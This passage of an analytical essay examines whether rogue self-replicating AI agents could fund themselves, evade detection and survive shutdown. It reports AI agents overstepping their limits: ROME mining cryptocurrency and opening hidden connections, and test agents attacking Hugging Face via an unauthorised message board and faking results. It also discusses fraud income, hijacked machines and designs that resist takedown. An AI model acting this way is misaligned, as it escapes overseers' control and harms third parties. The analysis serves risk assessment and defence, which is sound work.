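Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that models with at most 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 on their replication test by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

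The forecast will come true if a model of that size can complete the whole cycle on the eight imitation devices by the deadline, which is a few weeks away as of early December 2026. The improvement between generations of small Qwen models in Palisade's tests makes this fairly plausible. But completing a long chain reliably is harder than completing it sometimes, and GLM-5.2 took over every machine in only four of five trials.

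Even if the forecast is correct, a 30-billion-parameter model would be too big for one TV box, so each copy would have all the problems of a group of 15 boxes. A 4-gigabyte box might have room for a model of about 5 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, which would take up 2.5 gigabytes. If a model that small could do the whole job, each copy could run on a single cheap box, and unplugging one box would affect only the copy on it. The forecast gives no date for that, and a 5-billion-parameter model would have to improve much more than one with 30 billion.

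## Could the agent earn enough to grow?

An agent that rents its computers can multiply only if its copies earn more than they cost to run. Agents made some money in experiments in 2025 and 2026, but there is no public record of an agent covering all its costs for long without human help. Crime might pay better, and the best-known argument that rogue agents could become numerous relies on it.

### METR's path to a large population

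METR published that argument, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. It begins when a developer releases the weights of a capable model or somebody steals them. Some agents built on the model then start to act outside human control. They earn money, buy computing power with it and run more copies, which earn more money. If they can also hide enough of their machines to survive attempts to shut them down, they could become numerous enough to do serious damage. METR found no decisive barrier to this. Someone who deliberately releases an agent built on an open-weight model has already completed the early steps.

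METR considered how much the agents could earn from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and trick a company into paying them. It estimated that rogue agents would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of this market. The 5 percent is an assumption. Victims reported about $2.9 billion of these losses to the FBI in 2023, and 5 percent of that is only $145 million. METR's estimate therefore requires worldwide losses to be much higher than the reported ones, which is likely because many victims never tell the FBI. But some of the income would go to whoever laundered the money.

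The agents would then have to turn the money into computing power. METR thought they could probably get past basic identity checks. It also pointed out that they could use gaming GPUs, which anyone can buy in a shop. It estimated that these GPUs made up about 10 percent of the computing power then available for inference.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists the median price of renting an H100 in November 2026 as $3.92 an hour, or about $34,000 a year. At that price, agents that collected $200 million a year and spent it all on rent could keep about 5,800 H100s running.

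The number of human workers this would equal depends mostly on how much work one GPU can do. If each did the work of one person, as in Patel's example of the software engineer, the agents would equal 5,800 workers. But suppose each GPU ran 40 copies at 50 tokens a second, and each copy worked as well as a person for 168 hours a week instead of 40. The total would then be

5,800 × 40 × (168 ÷ 40) ≈ 970,000 workers

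An H100 can probably run that many copies at that speed only if the model is small, and today's small models are much less capable than a skilled person. The higher number is therefore a guess about future models, though even the lower number would match the size of a large criminal organisation.

METR later gave rogue replication a lower priority in its evaluations, and there is a good case for this. By the time agents can take business from professional fraudsters, people will be using the same models for fraud and anything worse they can do. Rogue copies might then add fairly little to the danger, and an evaluator with limited time could learn more by testing directly for the most harmful abilities. This argument is weaker if the agents can keep operating after the police have arrested everyone who launched them.

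### When one copy can pay for another

Suppose a copy earns r dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run, and starting a new copy costs s dollars. The copy saves r − c dollars an hour, so it can pay for a new one after

s ÷ (r − c) hours

*Self-Sovereign Agent* uses the same break-even condition and counts inference, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts as running costs. Failed attempts are included because an agent that succeeds at one job in ten has to pay for all ten out of what it earns from that one.

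For example, a copy might rent one H100 at $3.92 an hour and spend another 8 cents an hour on everything else, so c would be $4. Starting a new copy might cost $700, made up of a week's running costs held in reserve ($672) and $28 for setup. The table shows what would happen at different levels of earnings if the first copy also had a week's reserve.

| Earnings per hour | Time to pay for a new copy | Copies after a year, starting with one |
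|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 29 days | About 4,100 |
| $4.50 | 58 days | 64 |
| $4.10 | 292 days | 2 |
| $4.00 | Never | 1 |
| $3.90 | Never, and the reserve runs out after 280 days | 0 |

If hourly earnings fall from $4.10 to $3.90, a drop of about 5 percent, the agents die out instead of slowly multiplying. Above the break-even point, earning another 90 cents an hour leads to thousands of copies rather than two.

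The table assumes that nobody removes any copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* adds the condition that new copies must start faster than others are shut down, so a profitable agent can still die out. At $5 an hour, a copy needs 29 days to pay for its first successor. If providers closed accounts at random and each closure wiped out a copy's savings, copies would have to last about 42 days on average (29 ÷ ln 2) to replace themselves.

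The table also assumes that every new copy earns as much as the first, which is unlikely to stay true for long. If four thousand copies sold the same thing, they would drive down its price, and if they all ran the same scam, people would become wary of it.

Costs matter as much as earnings. Sarı finds that providers typically take about 46 percent off the price of H100s and similar GPUs for customers who accept that they may lose the machine at short notice. At that discount, the running cost in the example would fall to about $2.20 an hour. The copy earning $3.90 an hour, which was slowly losing money at full price, could then pay for a successor in 17 days. Interruptions would disrupt its work, but an agent that can reinstall itself may tolerate them better than most customers.

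Cheaper hardware would also help the agent. Sarı's median price for an RTX 4090, the gaming card that can hold a small compressed model, is 48 cents an hour. The agent would then have to earn only about $12 a day, but with a weaker model. A text-only agent needs no GPU of its own, and *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that several companies offer free hosting good enough for the harness. Nearly all of its running costs would come from using the model.

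A releaser who took income from the agent would slow its growth. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes one arrangement in which every copy sends part of its surplus to its developer. If the developer took half, each new copy would take twice as long to fund. In another, all the copies share one wallet with the developer, who could stop them from reproducing by emptying it. According to the paper, versions that pay the developer will probably appear before fully independent ones, since the developer has more reason to build them.

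### What agents have earned running shops

The best public accounts of agents in business come from Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI can run real enterprises. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early trial in 2025, in which the two companies had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop came close to succeeding but failed. Anthropic reports that in a second phase, the shop mostly stopped having weeks in which it lost money. The agent had opened branches in New York and London by then, although it still couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

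These conditions were easy because the customers were staff at an AI company, who were there for work anyway and were probably more patient with the shop than most people would be.

Andon Labs next tried an ordinary shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Luna found contractors, interviewed applicants and hired three people to do the physical work. Luna also bought far too many candles, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale, and made scheduling mistakes that forced the shop to close for three days. Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026, and later that month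 its losses had reached $13,000.

According to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, Luna had sold 800 items for about $25,000 after about four months, while its use of Anthropic's models had cost about $26,000. Averaged over every hour of that period, Luna brought in about $8.50 an hour and spent about $8.90 on the models. Its sales therefore fell just short of its model costs, even before it paid for stock, wages or rent.

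About $62,000 of the original money was left, which suggests a loss of $38,000. The real loss was probably larger, because Andon Labs presumably covered some of the shop's costs separately. If the shop took in $25,000 and its balance fell by $38,000, it spent about $63,000. Four months' rent and the AI would account for $56,000 of that, leaving only $7,000 for all the stock and three employees, whom Luna paid $22 to $24 an hour.

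A cheaper model would have greatly reduced part of this bill. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a price of about a dollar an hour for running MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, under certain conditions. Four months at that price would cost less than $3,000. A purely online business would also pay no rent and need no one to stock shelves.

Andon Labs has also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona negotiated with suppliers, hired staff and worked through a list of permits and approvals. Agents can do much of the organising that a small business requires. But in all of these cases the agent relied on a company that had a legal identity and a bank account, provided the starting money and absorbed the losses. An agent also could not have copied any of the shops onto another server.

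### Other ways to earn money

Freelance work online would suit a self-replicating agent much better, because the client never has to meet it. Agents have done poorly at this work, though the evidence is fairly old. The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that *Self-Sovereign Agent* discusses, gave agents complete freelance projects in areas such as game development, 3D animation and architecture. The agents did well on narrower tasks such as writing code, but even the leading ones produced acceptable work on only a few percent of projects (2.5 percent in one reported result).

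At a 2.5 percent success rate, an agent has to attempt about 40 projects to finish one. If each attempt costs $5, that project must pay $200 for the agent to break even, and the other 39 clients would leave bad reviews. Models have since improved a lot, particularly at long programming tasks, so an agent that chose its jobs carefully would probably do much better now. *Self-Sovereign Agent* reasonably points out that being good at one kind of paid work would be enough.

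The agent could also earn advertising money by writing. The same paper cites a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, slightly more than the dollar an hour that the cheap model costs. If the agent's costs were that low and its income stayed the same, it could save a week's running costs for a new copy in about five weeks. One good week is weak evidence, though, and websites that pay for content have a strong reason to remove accounts that publish 2,000 posts a week.

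An agent would need starting capital to trade. If it had to earn $4 an hour around the clock, it would need about $35,000 a year, which would take about $350,000 in capital at an annual return of 10 percent. Researchers have built many agents that trade shares and cryptocurrency, but *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites them only as work in progress and gives no profit figures. The agent would also be trading against firms with better data and faster computers, and a run of bad luck could shut it down.

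Cryptocurrency promotion has produced the largest sums. Terminal of Truths got $50,000 from Andreessen, and the wallet of Spore.fun's original agent held $114,000, enough to keep one copy running on an H100 for more than three years at $4 an hour. But these windfalls came from the agents' novelty, and once many agents have launched joke coins, new ones will struggle to get attention. The OpenLife agent sami is probably more typical. By June, it had earned about 2 percent of what it had spent.

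*Personality Self-Replicators* describes many attempts to make agents pay for themselves, including prediction markets, gig work and donations. Many fail and some succeed, but according to the post, the successes are very hard to separate from hype. Some people who advertise their agents' earnings are selling guides to making money with agents.

Even if the average copy loses money, a few lucky lines of copies could grow while most go bankrupt, and the survivors would pass on whatever had worked. The releaser can also pay for the early losses. With $10,000, they could run one copy on an H100 for about three and a half months with no income, which gives the agent time to try many ideas.

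### The ROME agent's mining

In at least one case, an agent started something that people normally do for money without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. (Mining means using computing power to run a cryptocurrency's network in return for new coins.)

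The team first assumed that someone had broken in or that their network was misconfigured. But the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals. When the researchers compared the times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. It hadn't been asked to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

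Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wide attention in March 2026. The headline goes further than the paper, which describes unauthorised connections and mining but no copy of ROME running elsewhere. The paper also gives no earnings and doesn't report that the agent controlled a wallet or spent any coins. The case is evidence that training can produce agents that take computing power for purposes nobody gave them, but it doesn't show that such agents can earn enough to keep themselves running.

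Mining would be a poor way for the agent to make money anyway. Ethereum, the main currency that people mined with GPUs, stopped using mining in 2022, and since then renting a data-centre GPU has generally cost much more than the coins it can mine are worth. Mining made some sense for ROME only because Alibaba was paying for the GPUs. The researchers complain that it took GPUs away from training and raised their costs.

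### Getting paid and staying paid

An agent that can do valuable work still has to collect the money. In the 2025 RepliBench tests, models completely failed the identity check for a cloud account, and banks are usually stricter than cloud companies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that agents will use cryptocurrency instead, since a wallet requires no name and belongs to whoever holds its key. Some cloud companies and services that provide access to models already accept it. The agent could earn and spend without a bank, but only with customers and suppliers who deal in cryptocurrency, which rules out most ordinary employers.

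Some cryptocurrency can also be frozen. No one can switch off a wallet, but the companies that issue the most popular dollar-linked coins can block particular addresses from using them, and often do when the police ask. An agent could avoid those coins, but it would then have to hold currencies that might lose a third of their value in a month. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut the old ones down. This seems optimistic, because a new token has value only if other people want it.

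Account closures would be a more routine problem. If an agent sells its work through a freelance site or social network, the company that runs the site can close its account, and the agent can lose its customers, its reputation and any unpaid earnings at once. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that this risk gives developers a reason to make their agents more independent, so that no single company can ruin them. But starting again elsewhere takes time, and the agent still has bills to pay while it does so.

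Competition could be the hardest of these problems to overcome. A rogue agent can afford to work for much less than a person, as *Personality Self-Replicators* argues, but it would also compete with agents that people still control. Those have the same low costs, along with bank accounts, legal contracts and owners whom a customer can sue. If they drive the price of a job down to roughly the cost of running an agent, r falls to about c, and funding a new copy takes a very long time. A rogue agent would also have to pay to hide. Its one advantage would be that it needs no profit beyond what it spends on copies, whereas a business has owners to pay.

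Costs could rise too. If Patel is right that better models will push up GPU rents, a more skilled agent won't necessarily have more money left over. Even a rich agent might not find enough GPUs to rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026, and in November Sarı could confirm that only 30 percent of H100 listings were available. A few copies could rent GPUs in this market much more easily than a few thousand could.

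Rogue agents would face less competition in crime than in honest work, because reputable companies don't run scams. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent rewarded for revenue might drift into crime even if its developer had meant it to do honest work. But rogue agents would still compete with human criminals, who can use the same models and already have experience, contacts and established ways to collect money. To get METR's 5 percent of the email fraud market, the agents would have to take victims from them or find new ones. The agents might win some of this competition, since they can work around the clock and aren't deterred by prison, but nobody has shown that they would.

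### Stolen computing power

An agent that runs on hijacked machines doesn't have to solve any of these problems. Its running cost is close to zero, so it can survive with no income, and its growth depends on how often it can break into new machines. The releaser may need to pay only for the first machine, which is one reason to take seriously the claim by Air and colleagues that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents.

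An agent that hijacks machines avoids paying for them, but someone else still pays and will want to know why an expensive GPU is busy. A cloud company whose customer pays on time has less reason to look. Hijacking also requires a break-in, which may leave traces even if the copy then does nothing noticeable. ROME had free GPUs and didn't need to break into the servers where it was training, but the firewall still reported its traffic.

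An agent could both rent and steal computing power, for example by renting one reliable server and stealing the rest. It would then need only a small income, but renting the server would leave a payment record, and the owners of the hijacked machines would have a reason to look for the agent.

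## How would anyone find the copies?

Finding a self-replicating agent means learning that it exists, locating every copy, and identifying the person who released it. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, researchers recorded the first few hours of Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, and counted infected machines for years. But almost a million machines were still infected six years later, and the group that companies formed to fight the worm couldn't establish who was behind it.

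Having more copies makes an agent easier to discover but harder to remove completely. Suppose that on any given day, there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody notices a particular copy. A single copy would then run for almost three years on average. If there were 1,000 copies, the chance that somebody would notice at least one of them that day would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

A large population would therefore not stay secret for long, but about 69 percent of those copies would still be unnoticed after a year. If defenders learned from the first discovery what to look for, and this made each copy ten times easier to spot, about 26 of the 1,000 would remain after a year and could make more copies.

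### What a copy gives away

| Signal | Who can see it | Do they have a reason to look? |
|---|---|---|
| Large file transfers | Device owner, network operator, any site that supplied the weights | Companies that monitor their networks do, but home internet providers mostly don't |
| Processor load and power use | Device owner, cloud company | Owners do if their own work slows down, but cloud companies expect rented GPUs to be busy |
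| Calls to a hosted model | Model provider, and to a limited extent the network operator | Providers do, because they already search for misuse |
| Cloud accounts and payments | Cloud company, bank or payment firm | Yes, but mainly for fraud, money laundering and unpaid bills |
| The same behaviour on many machines | Security companies, large network operators | Yes, this is part of their business |
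| Contact with decoy machines | Whoever runs the decoys | Yes, decoys have no other purpose |

A transfer of weights that would stand out on a monitored company network might go unnoticed on a home connection, where downloading a large game moves as much data. If a new copy gets its weights from a public site, the site can log the download, but so many people download popular models that the log entry would be little evidence of a rogue copy.

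Running a model also puts a heavy load on a computer, which its owner may notice. An RTX 4090 graphics card draws up to 450 watts, so running one at full power all month would add about $55 to an electricity bill at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour. The owner would probably hear the fans too. A TV box uses only a few watts, and its owner might notice only that films had started to stutter.

The model provider has the best chance of spotting a text-only agent. The network operator can usually see that a machine contacted the provider, but not what it sent. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. Those safeguards might not flag an agent that paid its bills by writing blog posts, since many legitimate customers use models for that.

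A cloud company knows who opened each account, how they pay and which machines they rent. But a customer who spends $94 a day on one H100 and pays on time looks like any other small AI business. Most signals reveal only one copy at a time, but cryptocurrency payments can reveal several, because most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger. If an agent funds its child's wallet from its own, as Conway Research's automatons could, anyone who identifies one wallet may be able to follow the payments to the others.

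Security companies can also connect machines by what they have in common. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* linked the Kimwolf botnet to an older one, Aisuru, partly because programs from both had the same signing certificate, made out to an absurd invented name. Copies of an AI agent would share a harness and instructions, which would be useful evidence. The weights would be weaker evidence, because an open-weight model's file is the same on a hijacked machine as on a legitimate user's computer.

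### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, imitates a computer with a security weakness. It has no ordinary users, so a visitor who tries to break in is probably an attacker or a researcher. Palisade Research has built decoys to distinguish AI agents from conventional attack programs. The decoys give visitors instructions that a conventional program would ignore but a language model might follow. A second test measures how quickly the visitor responds, since people usually take longer than models.

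*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), the paper that introduced Palisade Research's project of the same name, reported six potential AI agents among 813,202 attempts on decoys at ten internet addresses. By December 2025, the date of the newest public figures on the project's results page, the decoys had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. Of these, 14 passed the first test and three passed both, so about one interaction in 5.5 million came from a confirmed AI agent. The page lists the 14 as "potential AI agents", but its breakdown shows that they were attempts from only seven addresses, and that ten of the attempts came from three of those addresses.

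These numbers suggest that AI agents were a tiny part of the attacks on ordinary internet servers in 2025. But they are a year old, and agents have become much better at hacking since. The first test probably also misses some agents, because developers train models to ignore instructions planted by strangers. Even a confirmed agent may have had a person directing it, so none of the three is evidence of self-replication.

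Ten addresses are also very few, since the internet has roughly 3.7 billion usable addresses of the traditional kind. Suppose a copy has to examine 1,700 machines to make one new copy, as in the earlier example of the Palisade agent, and picks them at random. Even if 1,000 copies each did this, the chance that any of them would contact one of the ten decoys would be only about 0.5 percent.

Researchers can cover far more addresses if they listen without replying. A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses that records anything trying to connect. Before the Conficker worm appeared, CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego, was already using one to record attempts to reach the Windows service that the worm exploited. It saw at most 3,222 sources an hour until 21 November 2008, and it believes its data are among the few that cover the first hours of the outbreak.

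A newer comparison comes from Mozi, a botnet of devices such as home routers and video recorders. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found 172,706 infected hosts that had never contacted their roughly 2,000 decoy addresses, which reply to incoming traffic. A larger network telescope, with about 80,000 addresses that don't reply, had received traffic from all but 6,065 of those hosts.

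In the example above, a telescope of that size would receive about 37 contacts from the 1,000 copies. But a silent address records only that something tried to connect, so researchers would need a decoy or an infected machine to identify it as an AI agent. Telescopes also can't detect an agent that spreads only inside a company's network or rents all its machines.

### The attack on Hugging Face

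The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case of AI agents breaking into another organisation's systems. The agents were taking a hacking test and had not been released on purpose. They ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, although they also ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Still, the attack shows how long a large group of agents can go unnoticed, even by companies with security teams.

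The most detailed study of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July.

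OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong. According to its technical report, agents began in May to leave each other notes in an internal store of software packages. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced this to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Their advice may have seemed reasonable, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

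A week later, the agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed. Investigators found an unauthorised account and signs that somebody had gained administrator-level control. They took the store offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

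Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and that several signals, taken together, revealed the break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, adds that several security systems had detected parts of the attack, but nobody had connected these detections while it was happening. Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, said that thousands of failed attempts had obscured the successful one.

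According to Hugging Face's timeline, the operation lasted four and a half days, from the early hours of 9 July until shortly after the company cut off network access on 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on its servers for about two of those days.

OpenAI took longer. On 19 July, an alert about unusual requests involving accounts and permissions led it to agents that were attacking its own systems. It did not connect this attack to the one on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack had ended and 12 days after the agents reached the internet.

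The two companies linked the attack to the agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Until then, it could not tell which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. If someone had released the agents on purpose, Hugging Face might have had no other company to compare evidence with.

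OpenAI also had trouble finding everything that was still running. It reported shutting down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, then discovered another version running on 29 July. OpenAI owned the computers, so it could inspect them without asking permission. Investigators looking for copies of a released agent would often need help from thousands of computer owners, most of whom would not know anything was wrong.

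Reconstructing events afterwards also took a lot of AI. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth over six days to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained results that agents had faked, although the fakes the researchers found were small tests.

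Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. The commercial models it tried first refused because the material looked like hacking, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours, though such work would usually take days.

A released agent could be easier to notice than these were if it attacked as noisily and there was no hacking test to explain its behaviour. But if it broke into badly maintained machines, most of their owners would have no security team, and if it ran its own model, investigators would have only whatever transcripts they could recover from those machines.

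### Counting infected machines

Investigators often count the devices in a botnet by setting up a sinkhole. They take control of an internet address that the devices contact for orders, then record every device that connects.

The Kimwolf botnet was detectable because it was so large. When QiAnXin XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, received a sample of the program on 24 October 2025, the web address the program used for orders was already second in a popularity ranking kept by the internet company Cloudflare. A week later, the address passed Google for first place. Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies* reports that the botnet had been active since at least August.

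XLab took over one of Kimwolf's control addresses and recorded connections from about 2.7 million internet addresses between 3 and 5 December. The number of infected devices is different because home internet providers often reassign addresses, so the same TV box can appear under several. XLab also saw only part of the botnet, because other control addresses were in use and many boxes were switched off at any given time.

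XLab counted 1.83 million addresses on the busiest day and estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. Security Affairs' *Authorities arrest 23-year-old accused of running the Kimwolf botnet* reports estimates of more than two million from the security company Synthient and more than one million from the US Justice Department. Researchers also saw about 12 million addresses a week, or around six per device on Synthient's figure. Careful estimates can therefore differ by a factor of two, even for a botnet that contacts its operator constantly.

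Conficker's count was even more distorted. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed almost six years of sinkhole records, which contained 223 million different addresses for 2009 alone. They reduced the double counting by counting the addresses seen each hour instead of the total for the year.

The worm's operators had long since abandoned it, so the later figures mostly show how slowly people cleaned up their machines. Microsoft had released a patch before the worm appeared, but nearly a million machines were still infected in 2014. Asghari and colleagues found that people seemed to remove the worm even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP. National centres set up to help people remove infections did not visibly speed this up. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm nobody controlled was not worth contacting their customers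 about.

Mozi has lasted without an operator too. In late 2023 somebody sent its devices a program that was supposed to remove it. Nearly two years later, Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, similar to the numbers in earlier studies. Mozi's devices keep lists of one another, so the researchers could find many of them by requesting each device's list.

An AI agent that ran its own model on a household device would probably not last as long as these cases suggest. Conficker used little computing power and had stopped doing much that its victims would notice, whereas a TV box running even part of a language model would struggle to play films. An agent that ran only its harness on the device, with its model elsewhere, would use much less computing power, so these cases are a better guide to how long it would last.

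A larger problem is that a released agent may have no operator to report to. A sinkhole works only if the copies all try to reach an address that investigators can take over. If each copy worked alone with its own model, investigators would have to look for other traces, such as break-in attempts or payments. Copies that shared a model on a few GPU machines, as in the Toronto design, would have to keep contacting those machines, so whoever controlled one could list the copies using it. A model provider could find text-only agents in much the same way, by searching its accounts.

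Investigators can also use two incomplete searches to estimate how many copies both missed. If one search finds 1,000 copies, another finds 800, and 400 appear in both, then the second search found 40 percent of the first group. If it also found 40 percent of all copies, there are about 2,000 in total (800 ÷ 0.4). The two searches together found 1,400, so both missed about 600. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations this way. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same copies, such as those on networks that nobody monitors.

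### Tracing the releaser

Police and journalists have identified botnet operators, largely because operators leave records as they do business. On 28 February, the journalist Brian Krebs named a suspected operator of the Kimwolf botnet on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), after examining email addresses, registrations on criminal forums, and posts on Telegram and Discord. Canadian police arrested the suspect, a 23-year-old man from Ottawa, in May. According to the US government, investigators connected him to the botnet through internet addresses, account details, payment records and messages. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, and his guilt has not been proven.

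The U.S. Justice Department thanked about 20 companies and groups, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Google, Okta and PayPal, for helping with its action against Kimwolf and three other botnets. Between them, they run cloud servers, carry internet traffic, manage logins and process payments, so each could see a different part of the botnets' operations.

A person who launched an agent and never contacted it again would leave fewer records than Kimwolf's operator, who allegedly issued more than 25,000 attack commands and rented out hijacked devices to other criminals. Investigators would have to trace the copies back to the first machine, its rental account and the person who paid for it. Records of the launch might no longer exist by the time anyone knew to ask for them.

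Such an investigation can fail even with a great deal of help, as it did with the Conficker worm. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to arrests. Following the money did lead to some arrests in 2011, when police in several countries caught people connected with fake antivirus software that the worm had installed. But iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the industry group fighting the worm considered it a key failure that it could not attribute Conficker to any person or group.

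Many releasers might be much easier to find. Sigil Wen announced the automaton project under his own name, and someone who releases an agent for attention or out of conviction may want the credit. If a releaser used a hosted model, the provider may have the account details, payment records and first instructions. These records could identify the releaser even if the agent had since moved to another provider.

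Finding the releaser would help locate the copies if the person had kept a list of them or a way to contact them. Otherwise, the releaser might know where the first copy started but not where the others went.

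## Could the copies all be shut down?

Companies and police could probably stop most of the copies they found, but they would struggle to stop every copy, and a few surviving copies could start the spread again. An agent that depends on one of the best hosted models would be the easiest to stop, while an agent that carries its own weights, runs on thousands of machines with different owners and takes no orders from anyone would be the hardest. Police have broken up botnets with millions of devices, usually by taking over the channel that carried the criminals' orders, but an agent that needs no orders may not have such a channel.

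### Who could stop which copies

| Kind of copy | Who could stop it | How the agent might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only agent using a hosted model | The model provider or the company hosting the harness, by closing an account | Switch to another company |
| Weight-carrying agent on rented GPUs | The cloud company, by closing the account, or authorities, by seizing servers and money | Rent elsewhere, if it has money left |
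| Weight-carrying agent on hijacked machines | Each machine's owner, by cleaning and patching it | Break into other machines, or into the same one if the owner didn't patch it |
| Harness on hijacked devices, sharing a model on a few GPU machines | Whoever switches off the GPU machines | Set up the model on another GPU machine |

Model providers and cloud companies can act fastest, because they usually don't need to go to court to close an account that breaks their rules. But each company can act only against its own customers. A copy with savings and a second account at another company loses little when one account is closed.

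Authorities can also take an agent's money. When the United States and six other countries took down Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, they seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the US Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. At November 2026 prices, that would be enough to rent 250 H100s for a year. A seizure that large could ruin an agent that pays for its computers, but would have little effect on one that steals them.

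Network operators can block traffic to a particular address, or disconnect a home with an infected device until the owner cleans it. Blocking an address works well against copies that all have to contact the same place, but poorly against a text-only agent that uses a popular model, because the block would also cut off the provider's legitimate customers. A copy that carries its own model weights can keep running without a connection, though it couldn't earn money or spread.

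The owner of a hijacked machine can always stop the copy on it by unplugging the machine, but first has to know the copy is there. Patching the machine may be impossible, because many cheap devices stop receiving security updates soon after they go on sale, and some never receive any.

*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that defenders could also exploit security flaws in the harness. If thousands of copies run the same harness, one flaw might let defenders disable them all. People found many flaws in OpenClaw after it became popular, but its developers fixed them quickly, and an agent that can rewrite its own code might do the same. Defenders would also need legal authority to break into other people's servers.

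### Hidden clusters or a few providers?

METR argued in its 2024 analysis of rogue replication that a large population of agents could divide itself among many small, hidden clusters of GPUs, and that authorities couldn't practically find and shut down every cluster.

There is a good case that the copies could not all be shut down. Some companies rent out powerful GPU servers with little or no identity check. A small cluster of shop-bought gaming GPUs doesn't need much electricity, so it could sit in an ordinary office building. Criminal groups organised into separate cells have often survived determined efforts to destroy them.

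Suppose the agents had 200 clusters, and the authorities had a 95 percent chance of finding each one within a year, independently of the others. The chance that they would find them all is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 30,000. But on average they would close 190 of the 200 and take away 95 percent of the agents' computing power. METR's argument is therefore much stronger as a reason to doubt that the number of copies would reach zero than as a reason to expect a large and powerful population. Governments could also tighten the rules on selling and renting GPUs, which would make lost clusters harder to replace.

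The discussion under *Personality Self-Replicators* gives a reason to think the copies could all be shut down. In March 2026, the post's writer thought open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so any agent able to look after itself would need a model from one of a few companies. Those companies would have "a very powerful point of intervention", since they could all refuse to serve the agent.

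The companies able to block the agent would have to act together. If four blocked it and a fifth didn't, only the copies that had moved to the fifth would survive. The companies would also have to tell the rogue agent apart from legitimate agents that use the same harness.

This argument has also weakened since March. By October, the open-weight GLM-5.2 could complete the whole copying cycle in Anthropic's tests on imitation household devices. An agent that can fall back on a model like this would survive losing access to the leading private ones. It would still need a company willing to host the model or several expensive GPUs of its own.

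METR's argument applies best to an agent that carries its own weights and has enough money to rent or buy GPUs in many places, while the argument about providers applies best to a text-only agent that can't function without a frontier model. A person planning a release can choose between these designs, and someone who mainly wants the agent to survive has good reason to accept a weaker model whose weights nobody can withdraw.

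### The race between copying and removal

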